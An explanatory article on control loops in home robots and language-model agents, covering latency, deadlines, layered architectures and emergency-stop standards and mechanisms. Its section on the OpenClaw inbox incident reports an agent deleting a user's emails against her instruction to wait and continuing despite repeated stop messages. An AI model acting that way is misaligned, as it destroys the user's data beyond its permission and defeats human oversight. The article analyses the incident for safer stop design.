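# Control loops at several timescales in robots and AI agents: emergency stops, sensing, deliberation and reflection

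## Control loops, rates and deadlines

A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring, deciding and acting, in which each action affects the next measurement. Thermostats, cruise controls and robot arm motors use such loops. So do software agents that use a language model to choose their actions, since they read the result of one action before choosing the next. A machine that works among people needs several loops at once. It has to stop within milliseconds when somebody presses the stop button, respond within fractions of a second to a person in its way, plan an errand over seconds or minutes, and review its experience over hours or days. These loops share a body, sensors and often a computer, so much of the engineering goes into running each loop at its own rate without blocking or corrupting the others.

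### From a thermostat to an agent loop

A thermostat set to 20 °C controls a heater in a loop. When it measures 18 °C, it turns the heater on, the heater warms the room, and the next measurement is higher. When the room reaches 20 °C, the thermostat turns the heater off. A heater on a timer also warms the room, but it has no loop, so if somebody opens a window, the timer runs exactly as before.

Control engineers describe this loop with a reference *r* (the temperature wanted), an output *y* (the temperature measured) and an error *e* = *r* − *y*. In the simplest continuous version, the controller's action is proportional to the error, *u* = *K*·*e*, where the gain *K* sets how strongly it reacts. A household thermostat only switches on or off, but in both cases the feedback is negative because the action opposes the error.

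Enough delay in sensing, computation or actuation can destabilise a control loop even when its correction has the right sign, and so can too high a gain (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026, *Physical AI*). For example, if the thermostat receives the temperature from ten minutes ago, the heater runs for ten minutes after the room has reached 20 and later stays off for ten minutes too long. The room swings between too hot and too cold, although every decision was correct for the temperature the thermostat received.

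*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a control loop to people and institutions as well as machines, and divides the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. It lists several ways a loop can fail, including indicators that lag behind events, paralysis in deciding, and actions that come at the wrong time, all of which can happen even in a system with good sensors and good judgement.

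An agent loop is the cycle in which a language model reads its context, chooses a tool call or skill, waits for the result and repeats. The context is the text (and sometimes images) that the model receives on that pass; a skill is a ready-made routine such as "drive to the kitchen". In outline:

```
history = instructions + task
repeat until the task is done:
    context = history + latest observations
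    action  = model(context)      # choose a tool call or skill
    result  = execute(action)     # wait until it returns
    history = history + action + result
```

This loop works like the thermostat, in that the result of each action becomes part of the next measurement. But one pass takes as long as the model's answer and the chosen action together, which may be two seconds or two minutes, and in this plain form nothing that happens in that time reaches the model until the next pass. The software around the model sets the timing, so two agents with the same model can differ greatly in when they act. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, argue that this software, the runtime, increasingly defines what a language agent is, since it assembles the context, executes the tools, stores the state, schedules the work and handles recovery.

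### Period, latency, deadline and data age

People often say "fast" when they mean one of four different quantities.

The **period** of a loop is the time between successive runs. A loop that runs 100 times a second (100 Hz) has a period of 10 ms. **Latency** is the time from an event to the system's response to it. A **deadline** is the latest time at which a response is still useful or safe. **Data age** is how old a measurement is when a decision relies on it.

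A short period doesn't guarantee any of the others. Consider a mobile robot with an arm that helps an older person at home by fetching things, tidying, giving reminders, sending messages and placing calls. It drives down the hall at 0.5 m/s, and its obstacle loop decides every 20 ms whether to brake. People's positions come from a camera and a detection program. The camera takes an image every 100 ms. The program needs 300 ms to process each image, but it works on several in parallel, so a new result still appears every 100 ms.

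Each result is thus 300 ms old when it arrives. The obstacle loop, which runs fifty times a second, uses it five times before the next one arrives, at ages of 300, 320, 340, 360 and 380 ms. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, the gap closes at 1.5 m/s and shrinks by 57 cm in 380 ms. A person who is 1.5 m away in the latest result may therefore be only 93 cm away when the loop last uses it.

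Now suppose the person steps out of a doorway 1.2 m ahead. With brakes that slow the robot by 1 m/s every second, stopping takes half a second, during which the robot rolls 12.5 cm and the person walks 50 cm. To be at rest when they meet, the robot must start braking while they are at least 62.5 cm apart, which gives a deadline of about 383 ms. The latency depends on when the person appears relative to the camera and obstacle-loop cycles. In the worst case, the person appears just after the camera has taken an image, and the latency is 420 ms: 100 ms until the next image, 300 ms of processing, and up to 20 ms until the obstacle loop runs. This misses the deadline, but the average latency of about 360 ms meets it, so a test that reported only the average would pass this robot.

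Running the obstacle loop at 1,000 Hz instead of 50 would bring the worst case down to 401 ms, still too late. Cutting the image processing from 300 to 200 ms would bring it to 320 ms, and the robot would stop in time. (It could also just drive more slowly in a hall with doors, which is probably the cheapest remedy.)

In *4-D/RCS*, a design for unmanned army vehicles, Albus (1997) judged that a laser scanner producing one range image a second was probably too slow for high-speed driving, and that four a second was marginal. At the 65 km/h the design called for on roads, a vehicle travels 18 m between images at one a second and 4.5 m at four a second. According to *Physical AI*, an accurate estimate of an old state can be worth less than a rough estimate of the present one. For the robot in the hall, a crude distance sensor that gives a reading in 10 ms may be more useful than an excellent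 detector that takes 300 ms to produce a result.

### The loops of a home robot

The table lists the loops such a robot might run, with round design values for an imagined machine. These values broadly agree with the ranges in *Physical AI*, where motor and joint controllers react within microseconds to milliseconds, whole-body controllers work over tens of milliseconds, and task planners over seconds or minutes. Deliberation here means choosing goals, plans and next actions for the current task, and consolidation means merging, summarising, promoting or deleting stored memories.

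| Loop | Rate or period | What one run does | Deadline | Example of a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | About 1 kHz (1 ms) | Compares each joint and wheel with its command and corrects the motor current | The next run, 1 ms later | The motors hold an old correction for several runs; the arm overshoots and spills the tea |
| Touch and force sensing | About 100 Hz (10 ms) | Reads the pressure at gripper and bumper | Tens of milliseconds | The gripper goes on closing after it has met the person's fingers |
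| Obstacle and person sensing | 10 to 50 Hz (20 to 100 ms) | Updates the distances to people and furniture | A few hundred milliseconds, less at higher speed | The base is still rolling when the person steps out of the bathroom |
| Deliberation | Seconds to minutes | Chooses the next step of an errand | Set by the task | The plan to bring the walking frame is ready after the person has stood up without it |
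| Consolidation | Daily | Merges the day's notes into long-term memory | Before the next morning's routine | The nurse moved her visit to nine; the robot prepares for ten |

The period grows by a factor of 86.4 million from the top row to the bottom, but the deadlines do not follow the periods in any fixed way. Motor control has to finish before its next run, whereas the nightly consolidation may take four hours as long as it ends before breakfast. The deadline for deliberation depends on the task, since a pan on a hot stove allows much less time than a pile of laundry. A loop's authority to act, including whether it may phone the person's daughter, is separate from its rate.

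Nested loops also need to run at sufficiently different speeds. In a typical motor drive, a fast inner loop regulates current, a slower loop around it regulates velocity, and a still slower outer loop regulates position. *Physical AI* warns that when the speeds are too close together, loops that engineers tuned separately start to interact and may destabilise the mechanism.

Deadlines can also be part of the commands that pass between loops. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Hierarchical Control*, describes a delivery robot whose top layer holds a list of places to visit. This layer sends the one below a target position and a timeout of 200 steps. The lower layer steers towards the target, turns left whenever its whisker sensor touches an obstacle, and reports when the robot arrives or the steps run out. In both cases the top layer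 goes on to the next place. The timeout keeps an unreachable target from blocking the whole plan, but the robot may miss a delivery. A home robot bringing medicine would need a further rule for handling missed deliveries.

### Brooks, Gat and Albus

Layered control began as a reaction against designs in which information flowed one way, from sensing to planning to execution. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) recounts that most researchers structured robot software this way until about 1985. Planning took so long that the world could change and invalidate the plan before it was ready, and if one step had an unexpected outcome, the robot carried out the later steps in the wrong situation. Gat reports that the symptom was called "running researcher syndrome", because somebody had to chase the robot and hit its emergency stop after it took a wrong turn.

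*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides a robot's control system into levels of competence, each a complete behaviour from sensor to motor. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders, and level 2 explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. The highest, level 7, reasons about how objects behave and changes plans accordingly. Engineers build and debug level 0 first, then leave it unchanged. A higher layer takes control by replacing signals inside a lower one for a set time, which Brooks called suppression. If the higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower layer keeps using its own signals and still gives sensible, if less ambitious, results.

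The layers consist of small modules that run without a common clock and share no memory. Each input line holds a single message, and a new arrival overwrites the old one. Messages get lost, quite often by Brooks's account, but no module ever works through a backlog of stale ones. (The newest message can of course still be old, if its sender has fallen silent.)

His evidence was modest. Brooks (1985), in an earlier memo of the same title, had shown the system only in simulation. By 1986 a physical robot with twelve sonars had spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, though Brooks adds that the moving obstacles were kept slow. Levels 0 and 1 worked, and level 2 was unfinished. Gat thought the approach later reached its limit with Herbert, a can-collecting robot with no recorded flawless run. He quotes two researchers who had tried the method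 and found that a low level should sometimes override a higher one. In Brooks's wiring, higher levels override lower ones, and the researchers' objection is hard to dismiss for a robot with a stop button. The independence of the lower layers has lasted as a design principle. In the home robot, obstacle sensing has to keep working while the language model is still composing an answer.

Gat divided software by the kind of computation it does. The controller couples sensors tightly to motors and must finish each run within a short, fixed time. The sequencer chooses which of the controller's behaviours should be active, using a memory of what has happened so far. The deliberator does slow work, such as searching for a plan, in a separate process, and the active behaviour may change several times before the deliberator produces a result. "Fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the environment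 changes, so a planner could run in the controller if the environment changed slowly enough.

Two of Gat's rules for the controller concern old data and missed deadlines. Stored information should expire after a bounded time, which limits the harm it can do if it is false. The controller's algorithms should also detect their own failures, because they will fail on a real robot and the slower layers can repair only failures that are reported. His example is Alfred, a small cylindrical robot that entered a 1993 competition. Whatever else Alfred was doing, a safety routine slowed it near obstacles, stopped it when one came very close, and backed it away after a collision. Alfred came second in escaping from an office and was the only robot to complete a coffee delivery in a maze, although people had to tell it when the coffeepot was near. At least three groups had arrived at three such layers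 more or less independently, which is some evidence that the division follows from the problem rather than from one designer's taste.

*4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Albus, 2002) divides control into levels by timescale. The lowest level updates the actuators every 5 ms and plans 50 ms ahead. The next updates every 50 ms and plans 500 ms ahead, and the one above that updates every 500 ms and plans 5 s ahead. The level for the whole vehicle updates every 5 s and plans about a minute ahead. Higher levels plan ten minutes, two hours and 24 hours ahead. Wherever Albus gives both numbers, the planning horizon is about ten times the update interval, so each plan is replaced long before it runs out.

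Albus also removed the waiting line from the pseudocode above. At each clock tick, a node reads its input buffers, starts a planner if it needs one, writes its outputs and stops, without waiting for the planner to finish. The planner leaves its result in a buffer for a later tick. A robot with a language model needs something similar, because the model is also a slow procedure. However, the trials tested little of the upper hierarchy. The experimental vehicles had only the three lowest levels more or less complete, and with those they regularly drove more than a kilometre over rough ground without human help.

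It is hard to say how much of this today's designs inherited. The inheritance is fairly clear for robots, since *Physical AI* cites Gat when it describes the old pipeline and calls for perception, planning and control to run concurrently under explicit latency budgets. Fan and Lan found that software agents often resemble older architectures because of independent convergence, with no documented inheritance. Their ten historical architectures are models of cognition and include none of these three robot designs, so the finding applies here only by analogy.

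The daily loop has the least precedent in earlier robot architectures. Gat conceded that his architecture largely ignored learning. Albus listed the consolidation of new knowledge into long-term memory among the properties of 4D/RCS, but the three levels that ran on his vehicles had planning horizons of at most five seconds.

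## Why a single sequential agent loop is not enough

The argument against running a whole robot or a long-lived software agent on one plain agent loop has four premises:

1. The world changes while the model computes.
2. A blocked loop cannot read a stop request.
3. Several goals compete for one body or one account.
4. Slow background work delays urgent work.

The premises are independent, and each is true of only some systems. If none applies to a system, its designer can keep the single loop.

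### A person walks towards the robot

ISO 13855, the international standard on how far a safeguard has to be from a hazard, turns response time into distance. The current edition is the third, which ISO (2024) published in November 2024. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), it replaces the edition of 2010 and adds a calculation for mobile machines when nobody knows from which direction a person will come. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the general formula:

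*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*S* is the separation distance, *T* is the system's overall response time, and *K* is a person's approach speed, which is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for arms and hands. *D*<sub>DS</sub> is how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it detects them, and *Z* covers further allowances. The figures below leave out both *D*<sub>DS</sub> and *Z*, so they are somewhat too favourable.

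Suppose a language model needs 1.25 s to decide that the home robot should stop, and a simple obstacle rule needs 10 ms. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) takes about one second as typical for a single reasoning step. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 2.0 m in 1.25 s, but only 1.6 cm in 10 ms. *T* is longer than either decision time because it runs until the robot stands still. As in the doorway example, the camera and detection program need up to 400 ms and braking takes another half second, and the robot rolls towards the person in the meantime.

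| What decides to stop | Sensing | Deciding | Braking | Person walks | Robot rolls | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with camera | 400 ms | 1,250 ms | 500 ms | 3.44 m | 0.95 m | 4.39 m |
| Obstacle rule with camera | 400 ms | 10 ms | 500 ms | 1.46 m | 0.33 m | 1.79 m |
| Obstacle rule with a simple distance sensor | 10 ms | 10 ms | 500 ms | 0.83 m | 0.14 m | 0.97 m |

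Few homes have a hall where the robot could count on seeing a person 4.4 m away. The standard was written for industrial machinery, and its two speeds are for walking and reaching, so an older person who stumbles towards the robot may get there sooner than the table allows for.

Models are getting faster, which is a serious objection to the claim that a single loop is too slow. Each 100 ms cut from the model's response time shortens this robot's stopping distance by 21 cm. With a model that answered in 100 ms, the robot would need 1.98 m to stop, only 19 cm more than with the obstacle rule and the same camera. If the model always took 100 ms, the claim would be much weaker in this example.

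But a safety distance has to allow for the slowest answer, and a model that runs over a network has no tight upper limit on its response time. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, it by default aborts a request to a cloud model after 120 seconds without any response, and a request to a self-hosted model after 300 seconds. A 120-second wait is a nuisance in a chat, but it would give the person in the hall time to walk 192 m.

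Designers may also use the time a faster model saves for more thinking. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent loop that observes, retrieves memories, proposes an action, validates it and executes it. It recommends extra verification, more evidence or a person's confirmation before risky actions. These checks are sensible, but in a single loop they make the passes longest when the stakes are highest. A faster model also doesn't shorten the time a tool takes, such as a 20-second drive to the kitchen.

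### A stop flag read once per tick

OpenVINO's *Runtime* documents the main loop of a program that runs trained policies on robots (a policy here is a model that turns sensor readings into actions). In outline:

```
repeat, for example 30 times a second:
    if the stop flag is set: leave the loop
    read joints and cameras
    action = policy(readings)     # may take long
    send the action to the robot
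    wait for the next tick
```

The program checks the stop flag only at the start of each tick. If somebody sets the flag just after the check, the program still reads the sensors, runs the policy and sends one more action before it checks again. At 30 ticks a second this takes about 33 ms, if all the work fits into the tick. If the policy takes 1.25 s, the stop takes at least that long, and the robot carries out a new command after the person has asked it to stop.

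OpenVINO's developers chose this so that a stop never leaves the robot halfway through a command, and they acknowledge that a tick waiting for the policy or a slow sensor read has no time limit. Ending the loop also leaves the robot and its cameras connected and active. The stop flag is in effect a cancellation request to the planning software, so it can't serve as an emergency stop, which has to work without that software.

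OpenMind, which makes robot software, documents a loop that sleeps for one period, builds a prompt from the latest inputs, and waits for a language model to answer before repeating. With a period of 0.1 s (10 Hz) and a model that takes 1.25 s, the loop runs about once every 1.35 s. Other tasks in the program can run during the wait, so a separate stop handler could still work, but the loop doesn't build a prompt from newer inputs until the model has answered.

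Running the slow policy call asynchronously keeps it from delaying a stop request, but the program is then no longer a single sequential loop. In OpenVINO's asynchronous mode, for example, the policy runs in a separate thread while the main loop keeps ticking and takes actions from a queue. The program now has a fast activity that checks the stop flag and sends commands, and a slow one that computes them. A slow sensor read can still delay a stop request. The program must also account for the age of its data, since an action from the queue may be based on readings that are several ticks old.

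Asynchronous calls help less when the tool cannot stop halfway. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, when a message arrives while the agent is busy, the default mode lets the running tool calls finish, then adds the message to the context before the next call to the model. If the running tool call is a script that deletes 400 emails one by one, the message "please keep the ones from my bank" reaches the model after the last deletion.

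### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was going through her email. She had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the model's context, which triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a shorter version. By her account, compaction lost the instruction to wait, and the agent began to delete.

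Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and a screenshot of the conversation on his weblog. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent to describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands against the inbox. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on.

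Press reports describe the same events. In Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue recalls that the agent stopped only when she killed all its processes on the computer, and the agent later replied that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* also reports that she killed the processes by hand. These accounts rest on her posts and screenshots, so they are good evidence of what she saw but weaker evidence of what went wrong inside the software.

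OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes the agent as ignoring the director's commands. The model may have received her messages and carried on regardless, or the messages may still have been waiting to reach it. OpenClaw's current documentation lists two modes in which ordinary messages wait until the whole run has ended, but it is unclear which mode her agent was using in February. The incident is an example of the blocked loop only if her messages were waiting.

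Yue could apparently also have stopped the agent from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware, readers pointed out to her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", but none of her four messages consisted of that word alone. Release 2026.2.24 then added more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and began accepting trailing punctuation (OpenClaw, 2026). Two of her messages would now work. Each phrase still has to be the entire message, so "Stop don't do anything" would probably go to the model as ordinary text. A frightened user shouldn't have to guess the right wording, and a stop request that takes the same route as conversation can end up in the same queue.

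### One arm, several errands

Suppose the home robot is carrying a cup of tea to the living room when the person asks for her walking frame and a medicine reminder falls due. The robot has one arm, one base, one loudspeaker and one phone account. In the plain loop, the model receives the request only after the robot has delivered the tea. A second agent loop for the new request would receive it sooner, but the two loops might then send the base to different rooms.

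Doing things one at a time is a reasonable solution to this problem. OpenClaw's *Command queue* runs tasks in sequence within each session because simultaneous runs could collide over shared resources such as conversation state, log files and command-line input. Different sessions still run in parallel. Each run also records a claim to the session's transcript before it begins to answer, and the database checks this claim at every write, so a run that another has replaced cannot save outdated text. A home robot could similarly sequence the actions of its arm and its phone account separately, so that it could remind the person about her medicine while carrying the tea.

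An end-to-end policy is a convincing design for a single skill, such as folding towels. It maps camera images straight to motor commands without planning in language, and it can run 30 times a second. It produces one command per tick, so its commands don't conflict. But unless its training also covered when to make tea instead, or whether to message the person's daughter, something outside the policy has to start it, stop it and give it a goal.

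Even OpenVINO's runtime, which is built around such policies, allows a second source of commands. Before each action, its sample code checks whether a human operator has switched on remote control of the arm and, if so, sends the operator's action instead of the policy's. Xu also recommends dividing the work in physical systems, with a language model for planning and specialised trained controllers to meet the timing and safety constraints.

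### Background work and slow lookups

If the robot's nightly consolidation takes four hours and runs in the same loop that answers the person, a call for help made as it starts will wait four hours. OpenClaw runs scheduled wake-ups (runs started by a timer rather than a request) in their own lane so that slow background work doesn't hold up replies. Reviews of the agent's skills and background jobs from plugins, including one called dreaming, share three separate slots.

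OpenClaw uses separate slots because priority alone would not have been enough. It never interrupts a running job to make room for a waiting one, so if long jobs occupied every slot, an urgent message would have to wait whatever its priority. Priority is also limited within the queue. Once a background job has waited 30 seconds, newer urgent jobs can no longer move ahead of it. Since release 2026.2.24, OpenClaw also drops a scheduled wake-up if the session is busy when it falls due, because the wake-up would be out of date by the time the session was free.

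In many software tasks, the files stay where they are while the agent waits. A slow pass can still change the agent's actions as well as delay them, as it did in a case Khan and Lipizzi tested where nothing in the task was moving.

Their agent worked through 24 security alerts in four turns of six. Half the alerts were reworded duplicates of earlier ones. For each alert, the model chose to investigate it or skip it as a duplicate, but its context held only the last four exchanges, so earlier work dropped out. Before any investigation, ordinary program code checked a memory store to see whether the agent had already done it. The lookups in each turn shared a time limit of 100 ms. When too little time was left for another lookup, the agent investigated without one.

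Khan and Lipizzi kept the models, the alerts and the checking code the same and varied only how long each lookup took. The table gives the average number of redundant investigations, out of 12 duplicates, over five sets of alerts.

| Added delay per lookup | Lookups that fitted the budget | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (store in the agent's own process) | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
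| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8 to 9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms (typical of a cloud database) | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The store gave the same correct answers at every speed. Performance fell because checks never took place, and without them the models recognised only about five of the twelve duplicates. For both models, the difference between the fastest and slowest store had a p-value of 0.0079, the lowest possible for a test with five runs on each side.

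The result in the bottom row follows almost directly from the 100 ms budget that Khan and Lipizzi chose, because a 110 ms lookup cannot fit into it. They varied the budget for GPT-5-nano, and even at 500 ms per turn the agents made an average of 1.6 redundant investigations. Khan also develops the store they used. Another of their results does more to weaken the case for several loops. When the program loaded the store's contents once at the start of each turn, the agents made 0.6 and 0.4 redundant investigations, about as few as with the fast store. Both remedies, a faster store and fewer lookups, work inside a single loop.

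The experiment supports the limited claim that a slow operation can cause wrong actions even in a task where nothing moves, because designers cap the total waiting time and some checks are then skipped. Khan and Lipizzi derive the practical rule that one lookup per turn is enough if the turn depends only on facts from earlier turns, but lookups are too far apart if a mistake can arise between them.

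### When one loop is enough

Let *C* be the longest time that one pass through the loop can take, including the tool call, and *M* the longest time that the model can take. An event that happens just after the loop has read its context waits up to *C* for the next reading and then up to *M* for a decision. As a rough test, one loop is fast enough if *C* + *M* is shorter than the shortest deadline of any event the system must handle, including a person's request to stop.

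The home robot fails by a wide margin. With a 20-second drive and a model that takes 1.25 s, *C* + *M* is 22.5 s, but the robot had only about 0.38 s to start braking when the person stepped out of the doorway in the earlier example. An agent that answers questions about a fixed set of documents passes easily. So does a coding agent that works on a private copy of a program, if a person reviews the result before anybody uses it. A stop request that takes ten minutes to get through then wastes only some computing time. Batch jobs such as a weekly report are similar, as long as they don't share an account with more urgent work.

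Whether a single loop is enough can depend more on the agent's permissions than on its model. An inbox agent that can only write a list of suggestions is safe in a single loop because the user can ignore them. If the same agent can permanently delete emails, it needs a stop that takes effect within seconds. OpenClaw's default time limit for a single model attempt is 48 hours, which is reasonable for long jobs but too long to protect an inbox.

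## The emergency stop

An emergency stop is triggered by a person, overrides every other function, and works without the planning software. The home robot has a red button on its body for this, and perhaps a second that the person wears on a cord. Pressing either button must halt the wheels and the arm whatever the language model is doing, even if its program has crashed.

In everyday speech "stop" covers several other things as well.

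| Kind | Trigger | Effect | Example with the home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person, with a single action | Movement ends, and the motors have no power until somebody resets the stop | The gripper has caught the person's sleeve and she presses the button |
| Protective stop | A safety function, automatically | Movement ends; the motors may keep their power | A sensor detects a foot just in front of the wheels |
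| Pause | A person or a program | The robot holds still and keeps its task | It waits with the tea while a visitor passes |
| Cancellation | A request to the planning software | The robot abandons the task and may begin another | "Never mind the tea" |
| Shutdown | A person or a program | Motors and computers switch off | Somebody wants to replace the battery |

None of the other ways of stopping a robot can replace an emergency stop. A cancellation works only if the software reads it. A pause leaves the motors powered, so a fault in motor control can still move the arm. An orderly shutdown may take too long, and it also switches off the computer that could call for help.

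A protective stop is often much faster than an emergency stop because it doesn't wait for a person to react. If the person needs one second to notice a problem and reach the button, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 50 cm before the button is pressed. A stop circuit that takes 20 ms adds one more centimetre. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stop functions, therefore treats the button as a supplement to guards and sensors. The button is for hazards that the sensors miss, such as the sleeve.

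### Stop categories and ISO 13850

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes power from the motors immediately. This is an uncontrolled stop, since the control system no longer influences how the machine comes to rest.
- **Category 1** uses motor power to bring the machine to rest in a controlled way, then removes it.
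- **Category 2** is also a controlled stop, but the motors keep their power afterwards.

A category 0 stop can take longer and cover more distance than a category 1 stop. Under category 1, the home robot brakes from 0.5 m/s in half a second and rolls 12.5 cm. Under category 0, without mechanical brakes, it coasts. If friction slows it by 0.2 m/s every second, it rolls 62.5 cm, and on a ramp it may not stop at all. With brakes that clamp when the power is cut, it could stop in less than 12.5 cm, but the abrupt stop might tip it over if the arm is extended.

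ISO 13850 permits categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop and rules out category 2, because the motors must end up without power. The manufacturer chooses between the two in a risk assessment. The emergency stop must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode. After someone presses the button, the stop command stays in force until a person resets it by hand. The reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. The button is red, and its background, if it has one, is yellow. The stop must not disable anything that helps to free a trapped person.

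The standard also requires a minimum reliability of performance level c, on a scale from a to e. At that level, the stop function may average between one and three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, or roughly one every 38 to 114 years of continuous use.

Designers must also define what each button stops, which the standard calls its span of control. On the home robot, the button should cut power to the wheels, arm and gripper but leave the microphone, loudspeaker and phone connection running, because a person whose foot the robot has pinned may want to call her daughter through it.

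### From the button to the motors

In a typical category 0 circuit, a small current flows through the button's closed contacts to a safety relay, usually along two separate wires. Pressing the button mechanically forces the contacts apart. This stops the current, the relay opens, and the motor drives lose the signal that lets them produce torque. The electromagnets that hold the brakes open also lose their current, so springs press the brakes shut. A broken wire or a pulled plug also interrupts the current, so it stops the robot too.

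No step in this chain depends on the language model or the program that runs its tools. The relay sends the planning computer a message that the motors are off, so the software can mark its task as interrupted. The motors remain without power even if the computer does not process the message.

A category 1 circuit adds a timer. When the current stops, the drives receive a command to brake, and the relay removes their power after a fixed delay whether or not they have braked. For a robot that needs 500 ms to stop, the delay might be 600 ms. The timer matters because a controlled stop relies on the motor controller, which may be the part that has failed.

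A wireless stop button, such as one on a cord around the person's neck, sends a signal continuously, and the robot stops if the signal stops. If the button sent a signal only when pressed, a dead battery would disable it without anyone noticing. On the Husky A300, a wheeled robot described in MYBOTSHOP's *Robotic Manipulator Safety*, two red buttons disconnect the power to the drivetrain, and an optional wireless stop engages automatically if the robot loses contact with the transmitter.

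### Spot's check-ins

Boston Dynamics built a software version of this arrangement for Spot, its four-legged robot, and published the interface. According to the company's *E-Stop Service*, one or more external programs, called endpoints, must keep confirming that they can reach the robot. One endpoint is often enough. For example, DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* says that when an operator controls Spot from the manufacturer's tablet, the tablet is the only endpoint.

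First, a client sends a configuration that lists the endpoints and gives each one a timeout. Each endpoint then registers under its role. From then on, it must check in before its timeout runs out, and each check-in must return the number from the robot's last reply with every binary digit flipped, so 0110 becomes 1001. A wrong number doesn't reset the timer. The right number shows that a live program is responding and that the message isn't stale, but it doesn't protect against an intruder, since anybody can flip the digits.

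Each check-in also carries one of three stop levels. NONE allows motor power but does not turn it on. SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes Spot try to halt and sit down before it cuts the power, and CUT cuts the power immediately. The most restrictive level among the endpoints applies, so any one endpoint can trigger a stop even if the others send NONE.

Suppose the timeout is three seconds. The client code that Boston Dynamics (2023) supplies checks in every third of the timeout by default, so once a second here. The robot tolerates one lost message, and two in a row bring it to the limit. If the wireless link fails just after a check-in, the following happens:

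| Time since the last check-in | What Spot does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 s | Carries on as before |
| 3 s | Tries to stop and sit down |
| About 6 to 7 s | Cuts motor power, seated or not |

The default in the interface file by Boston Dynamics (2022) typically gives Spot three to four seconds to reach a safe position before the final power cut. Pressing the stop button on the tablet while the link is down has no effect, because the message can't arrive. The timeout is therefore the worst-case latency of this stop, excluding the time the robot needs to sit.

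A shorter timeout makes the stop faster but also triggers it more often. With a timeout of 0.3 seconds, any wireless dropout of that length would make Spot sit down wherever it was, including on a staircase. Boston Dynamics allows timeouts of up to 65,530 seconds for its main endpoint, so a robot could keep walking for about 18 hours after losing contact.

The client code also contains a small case of the blocked loop. Stop requests and check-ins share a lock, so a stop request has to wait for any check-in already in progress. If that check-in hangs, the stop request is held up too, by default for up to one timeout. The robot's own timer limits the damage because it runs out at about the same time.

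The check-ins also run in a background thread, which by default continues even if the rest of the operator's program has frozen or the operator has left. They are therefore good evidence that a link exists but much weaker evidence that somebody is watching. A programmer can write a further test to run before each check-in.

Pressing stop on the tablet counts as an emergency stop because a person triggers it, while a timeout works like a protective stop. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes the service as a secondary mechanism, and since software release 3.3 Spot can run without it. DroneDeploy also mentions a physical button at the rear of the robot that cuts motor power. Hardware and software stops coexist, and any active one prevents the motors from receiving power.

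Spot's ordinary power commands require a lease, which is temporary permission to control the robot, according to Boston Dynamics' *Source code for bosdyn.client.power*. The emergency stop's check-in message has no field for a lease, so an operator can stop Spot while another program controls it.

Loss of contact can also trigger a series of milder measures. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example in which Spot records the event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts to walk back after 15, switches off its motors after 25 and shuts itself down after 60. Walking back is useful when the radio fails at an industrial site, but it would be the wrong response to a press of the emergency stop button.

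### Stops that cause harm

Boston Dynamics recommends letting Spot settle, where possible, before cutting power to its motors, because the robot drops if they lose power abruptly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey published in July 2026, argues that no response is safe in every situation, since stopping at once can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in contact with something. It proposes moving the robot to whichever state carries the least risk for the task.

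In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that a humanoid that loses power can fall over and crush somebody. Some now weigh close to 200 pounds (90 kg). If a rigid body of height *L* topples like a pole, its top hits the floor at about √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.7 m this is 7 m/s, more than four times the walking speed in ISO 13855. A robot whose knees fold falls differently, and manufacturers are trying to use this. The founder of Neura Robotics told Mint that its 80 kg model first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate avoids the problem with a wheeled base that keeps the weight low by holding the battery and electronics. Wheels look like a much better choice for a home robot, unless it has to climb stairs.

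**A joint that drops under gravity.** Some arms stay up only while their motors push. Trossen Robotics' *Product Warnings* lists three events that make its robot collapse: loss of power, loss of connection to the control computer, and the end of the control program, whether by interruption or a crash. Stopping the software on such an arm therefore drops the load. Brakes can limit the fall if they close quickly. A load in free fall drops 1.2 cm in 50 ms and about 20 cm in 200 ms, which is far enough for a pan of soup to spill and scald someone.

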